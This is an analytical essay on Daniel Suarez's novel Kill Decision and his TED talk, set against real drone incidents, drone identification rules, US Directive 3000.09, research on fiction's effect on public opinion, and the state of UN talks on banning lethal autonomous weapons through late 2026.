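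A fully autonomous drone would have needed no control antenna, so the suspects might not have left a glove on one. But someone would still have had to bring the explosives to Leipzig (through Serbia and Bulgaria, according to h.ua), hide them near the airport and prepare the drones. The cost of that work makes the price of a quadcopter seem fairly unimportant.

The Leipzig case is less encouraging about deterrence. Suarez worried that victims would not know whom to punish, but Germany reached a firm conclusion and still chose a mild punishment, possibly because it did not want a wider conflict with Russia. The investigation also took four weeks. If the plane had exploded and killed people, the public would have demanded a response within days, and investigators would have had less of the drone to examine. A false-flag attack could start a war before an investigation of that length was finished.

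In September, parts of another drone turned up near Wunstorf Air Base in northern Germany. The Insider's *German prosecutors open new investigation after drone wreckage found near military base* (2026) cites German media reports that it was the same model as the Leipzig drone, and that the model was not on general sale. The match helped to connect the incidents because the design was unusual. It would have meant much less if contract factories had copied the drone by the thousand, as in Suarez's scenario.

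A drone hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant and exploded, and the prosecutor's office closed its investigation in October 2026. According to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026), too little of the drone remained for investigators to reliably establish its origin. They also found no grounds to believe that anyone had meant to attack Estonia. A security official said similar incidents could happen as long as Russia's war in Ukraine continued. Auvere shows that a drone can stay unidentified, but the incident may have been an accident with no attacker to find.

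After the 2019 attack on Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais, the Houthi movement in Yemen claimed responsibility, while the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied it. Sixteen months later, Iran's Revolutionary Guard flew triangular drones in an exercise. Gambrell (2021), in *Iran tests suicide drones*, noted that they resembled those used in the 2019 attack. The resemblance suggests who designed the drones, but an ally could have launched them. Iran would not have needed to plant false clues if the Houthis were willing to take the credit.

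Abqaiq also counts against the Hoover Institution essay's forecast that advanced drones were "quite unlikely" to spread widely and rapidly. The essay's main reason was that precision drones need a sophisticated satellite navigation system, which the United States, Russia and China had but Iran and North Korea did not. But a country can use another's satellites with a receiver that anyone can buy.

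The essay was right that a small drone from Amazon is very different from a Predator. But it underestimated how much damage people could do with something in between, such as the Hornet drones that Ukraine uses against Russian convoys. Even modest air defences were supposed to detect drones, yet the drone at Leipzig reached the plane.

### A signed identity for every drone

To prevent anonymous attacks, Suarez wanted every drone in public places to be identifiable. In 2012 he asked for registration and visible markings, so that people could see who owned a drone. In 2013 he proposed that manufacturers build a cryptographically signed identity into each drone. Anyone could then use an app to see nearby drones and where they had been. Sensors and unarmed civic drones would detect any that did not identify themselves and alert people. In high-security areas, the civic drones might catch the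 intruder in a net and drag it to a bomb disposal site.

Englert and colleagues propose much the same in more detail, although they would prefer that nobody developed lethal autonomous weapons at all. Each machine would have a unique number identifying its nation, manufacturer and model, a registered custodian who is legally responsible for it, and a log like an aircraft's flight recorder. It would sign its messages with a secret 4,096-bit key stored in tamper-resistant hardware. Anyone could check a signature with the matching public key, which an authority would keep, but only someone with the secret key could produce one. The signed message would have to include the time and position, or an attacker could record it and replay it from another drone.

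Current rules make it only partly possible to trace a drone to its operator. Since September 2023 the United States has required most drones to broadcast an identification number, their position and speed, and the location of the pilot or the take-off point. The European Union introduced similar requirements for many drones in January 2024. People nearby can receive the broadcasts on a phone, much as Suarez wanted, though in the United States only the authorities can look up the owner. The American rules require tamper-resistant equipment but don't require the broadcasts to be cryptographically signed, so a person with a suitable transmitter can fake the broadcast of a drone that isn't there.

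Signatures would fix that weakness, and they would help airport police tell a surveyor's drone from an unregistered one. The police would still need radar or cameras to notice a drone that broadcasts nothing. A more basic problem is that an attacker can leave the identity out. A grey-market factory has no reason to install one, and somebody who builds a drone at home doesn't have to. A missing signature also wouldn't show who sent the drone. At Karbala it would not even have cleared the Americans, because they could have switched theirs off.

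## What part has the book played in the debate over banning autonomous weapons?

Some scientists admired *Kill Decision*, but it seems to have had little direct influence on the debate over a ban. Suarez's TED talk made the political argument more openly and probably reached more of the people who care about the issue. The treaty he asked for does not exist. In November 2026, states agreed to two more years of talks without committing to binding rules.

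### From knights to drones

Suarez gave the talk in June 2013, less than a year after the novel came out. In the transcript on Amara, he starts with the year 1400, when armour and castles cost so much that the few people who could afford them dominated everyone else. Gunpowder and cannon made both obsolete, and the size of a ruler's army began to matter more. Nation-states arose to organise the larger armies. Leaders who relied on more of their people had to share power with them, and representative government began to form. Autonomous weapons need very few people, so Suarez fears they could reverse "a five-century trend toward democracy".

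The dates fit this story badly. England had a parliament, and several Spanish kingdoms had assemblies that included townsmen, well before cannon decided wars. Armies then grew enormously between 1500 and 1789, while many of these assemblies lost power. The French Estates-General did not meet between 1614 and 1789, but Louis XIV raised several hundred thousand soldiers in that time because he could tax and recruit without its consent.

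The link between mass armies and votes is stronger from the French Revolution onwards. Britain, for example, extended the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after millions of them had served in the First World War. But the Soviet Union also had an enormous conscript army, and its people got no say in return. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973 and went on holding elections. A mass army may give ordinary people bargaining power, but democracy can evidently continue without one.

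A narrower version of the argument, that rulers need obedient soldiers and soldiers sometimes refuse orders, is more convincing. In Petrograd in 1917, troops who had been firing on crowds mutinied, and the tsar abdicated within days. Drones would not have changed sides. This version doesn't depend on what gunpowder did to feudalism, and it applies to a government's use of force at home as much as to war. But the treaty talks are about armed conflict, which is a problem for Suarez because an agreement might not cover a government that used such drones against protesters.

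His point that phone records can reveal a movement's organisers raises the same worry. Without needing an army, killers could murder a few people early on and make others hesitate to speak up.

### What the American directive requires

Suarez hoped that an American rule could help lead to a treaty. He told his audience that a Defense Department directive of November 2012 required a human to be present in all lethal decisions. In his view, the directive had temporarily banned autonomous weapons in the US military, and the government needed to make the ban permanent.

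The directive, number 3000.09, is looser than that. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", and a person can exercise judgment well before the shot. If a commander studies a stretch of desert, concludes that only enemy tanks are there, and releases a drone that finds and attacks them by itself, that may well count as appropriate, although nobody approves the individual attacks. The directive requires senior officials to approve most lethal autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

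This requirement may have looked like a ban in 2013 because no such weapon had met it. Suarez also had reason to say "temporarily", since the 2012 directive would have expired after ten years. The department reissued it in January 2023 with the same phrase about human judgment and still without a ban. Making the directive permanent would therefore not have given Suarez what he wanted.

He also cited the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, which he thought had "largely worked". That is defensible, although the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. He was less hopeful about robots, and expected autocrats and criminals to automate war anyway, but he asked democracies not to join them. His ban would therefore be partly a promise by democracies to restrain themselves. He wanted it in place before a devastating attack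 made them rush to buy autonomous weapons, which is what the villains of his novel are trying to bring about.

### Who has cited the novel, and for what

Most praise for *Kill Decision* is about its story and science. Publishers Weekly called Suarez "a legitimate heir to Michael Crichton". Kirkus Reviews found the book "eerily unsettling, if not quite plausible". Macknik also compared Suarez to Crichton and recommended the book in Scientific American, in a series on neuroscience in fiction. He took no position on a treaty in his review.

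In a 2019 review on Robotics Through Science Fiction, Murphy used the novel to explain what a swarm is. She mentions that it "also covers the ethics of lethal autonomous weapons", but her review is about robotics, and for further reading she suggests a chapter of a robotics handbook. Wakefield's interview in The Spectator came closer to politics, because in it Suarez argued at length that democracies should not kill by algorithm.

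A recommendation on the book site BookDNA suggests that the book had readers in the American defence establishment. In it, an author recalls emailing "all my Department of Defense colleagues" when the book came out, to tell them that a novel had finally got swarms and lethal autonomous weapons right. The entry doesn't name its writer. It could be Murphy, whose review praises the same things and makes the same comparison with Crichton, so it may not be a second opinion. The email also doesn't show that the book changed policy.

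The clearest link between the novel and the campaign for a ban is a notice of a few lines by Stop Killer Robots, which directed readers to a German newspaper's interview with Suarez about the book. The campaign highlighted his complaint that no international legal framework existed for fully autonomous weapons. It was using Suarez as a commentator on these weapons, and the novel's plot gave it the occasion to do so.

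Formal citations of the novel in law, military writing or arms control appear to be very few, and none is prominent. Suarez's TED talk had nearly two million views on TED's site at one count, and Murphy recommends it separately from the book. The talk is also much easier to use in an argument about a treaty because Suarez explicitly calls for one in it, whereas in the novel Odin ends up wanting the public to vet the weapons.

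### Does fiction move the debate at all?

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, has interviewed the campaigners and watched them at work. In Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), she reports that science fiction held them back at first. Journalists were illustrating articles on military robots with the Terminator as early as 2007. Humanitarian organisations turned down a group of worried scientists who asked for help, because they feared that people would dismiss the subject as science fiction or accuse them of spreading Hollywood fears. The organisations did not launch their campaign until April 2013.

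Greg McNeal of Forbes still accused the campaign of "scare-mongering" through Hollywood archetypes. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who defends autonomous weapons, told a UN meeting in Geneva in May 2014 that the campaign's position rested on "pathos" and "hype". An NBC writer asked whether hysteria might hold back technology that could save lives.

The campaigners replied that they had said from the start they were not talking about the Terminator. Carpenter, who attended the Geneva meeting, supports their account. She writes that no campaigner mentioned RoboCop or the Terminator in arguments on the floor, and that the speakers who brought up science fiction were defenders of the weapons who wanted to make the campaign look silly. In their reports and their remarks to governments, the campaigners discussed proportionality and the difficulty of telling soldiers from civilians. They used the phrase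 "killer robots" only with the public. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, explained the choice by saying that "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor".

This answers only part of the charge. A group called Stop Killer Robots benefits from decades of films, whatever is in its legal papers. But the campaign's main argument was about whether a drone can recognise a civilian, which the group's name doesn't affect. *Kill Decision* is less open to the charge than most fiction on the subject because its machines never rebel, though it makes a working swarm look much closer than it was in 2012.

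Carpenter also reports on a national survey from May 2013, in which her university asked Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which blockbusters they had seen, including *The Terminator*. Half of the respondents got the film questions first. If thinking about the Terminator frightens people into opposing the weapons, that half should have been more hostile, but Carpenter reports no significant difference. Having seen the films made no significant difference either. Most opponents who explained themselves gave moral reasons, such as the need for human judgment or for somebody to answer for mistakes. Some worried, as Suarez does, that a tyrant could use the machines.

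The test was mild, because a question about a film title exposes people to very little fiction, and even Americans who have never seen *The Terminator* know roughly what happens in it. Kevin Young and Carpenter's 2018 study in *International Studies Quarterly* had more mixed results. Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and reminding people of such films strengthened the opposition of the heaviest viewers. Watching the films may not have caused the opposition, since people who already distrust armed machines may enjoy films about them. The effect of the reminder is better evidence because the researchers controlled who received it, but it appeared among people who had already seen many of these films. Neither survey measured the effect of reading a 400-page novel.

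### Slaughterbots

Campaigners did bring a short film, *Slaughterbots*, to the treaty talks in Geneva, showing it at a side event in November 2017 while government experts were meeting there. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the roughly eight-minute film with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. In it, a salesman on a stage presents a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers soon use such drones to kill politicians, and then students who had shared a political video online.

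The students in *Slaughterbots* die almost as Suarez had described in his talk four years earlier. This doesn't show that the filmmakers borrowed from him, since anyone who thought about cheap drones and social media might have imagined the same scene. The film leaves out the novel's ant-based swarming, and each drone simply has a description of its victim. It was also made for the debate over a ban. It is short enough for a delegate to watch over lunch, and it ends with Russell asking for action.

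Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, objected that the film's story needs several unlikely things to be true at once: governments mass-produce tiny killer drones and fail to keep them from terrorists, no good defence exists, and the terrorists can organise large-scale attacks. Most of this also applies to *Kill Decision*. Suarez answers the point about governments by having contractors build the swarm in secret. He says less about defences. A wire net can stop a small quadcopter, and armies in Ukraine now hang nets over whole roads.

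Neither the film nor the talk visibly changed the position of a major military power.

### Where the ban stands

The talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW, which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or cannot be aimed at soldiers alone. Its members took up autonomous weapons in 2013, a few months after Suarez's talk. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A formal group of government experts then took over, and in 2023 the members told it to draw up elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026.

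Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the group's draft, and by August 2026 the campaign counted more than 70. The group's chair told a preparatory meeting that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September (United Nations, 2026). AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the text, which 128 countries accepted, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

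The Review Conference in November had to decide on the next step. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating rules, but the meeting ended on 21 November with a weaker decision, to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. CCW members decide by consensus, so one objection can block an agreement. Max Tegmark, founder of the institute behind *Slaughterbots*, complained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states had settled for talking "for the 14th year".

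No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and large majorities there have backed resolutions on autonomous weapons. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the first in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) lists Russia and India among those against, and China and Israel among those abstaining. The full Assembly passed another in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and a third, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states backed a new resolution in the committee.

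The resolutions that won these majorities express concern and call for more discussion, so a government can vote for them without supporting a ban or giving up its weapons programme. The abstentions in 2024 are a better guide to the opposition a ban would face. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations* lists abstentions by China, India and Israel, but also by Ukraine, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia.

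### The case against a ban

Arkin argues that soldiers commit many of their crimes out of fear, anger or revenge, and that an autonomous weapon without these feelings might follow the laws of war more reliably. If so, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. But the machine would have to be good at recognising civilians and people who surrender, and the drones used in combat so far give little reason to think it would be. Arkin could answer that a permanent ban would also rule out better machines that may come later.

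Much of the humanitarian case for a ban would weaken if autonomous drones never hit the wrong person. Suarez's case would remain as strong, because that accuracy would make the drones even more useful to a small group of secret killers. Someone who accepts his political argument should want limits on who can field these weapons and how many they can field, however accurate the weapons become.

Enforcement is a harder problem for both. Inspectors can look for a uranium enrichment plant, but the difference between a drone that waits for a person's approval and one that doesn't may be a few lines of software. A country could sign the treaty, keep the approval step in peacetime and remove it in the first week of a war. The standard definition is also broad enough to cover missile interceptors, which few governments would give up, so a workable treaty would probably have to forbid certain uses,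 such as attacks on people, and allow others.

Supporters of a ban often point to landmines. In the 1990s, consensus talks in the CCW produced only partial limits on them, so a group of states negotiated outside it and signed a full ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but most countries gave up the mines. The hundred or so countries that want binding rules on autonomous weapons could do the same. But the precedent has become less encouraging. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. All but Finland had also abstained in the 2024 vote on autonomous weapons.
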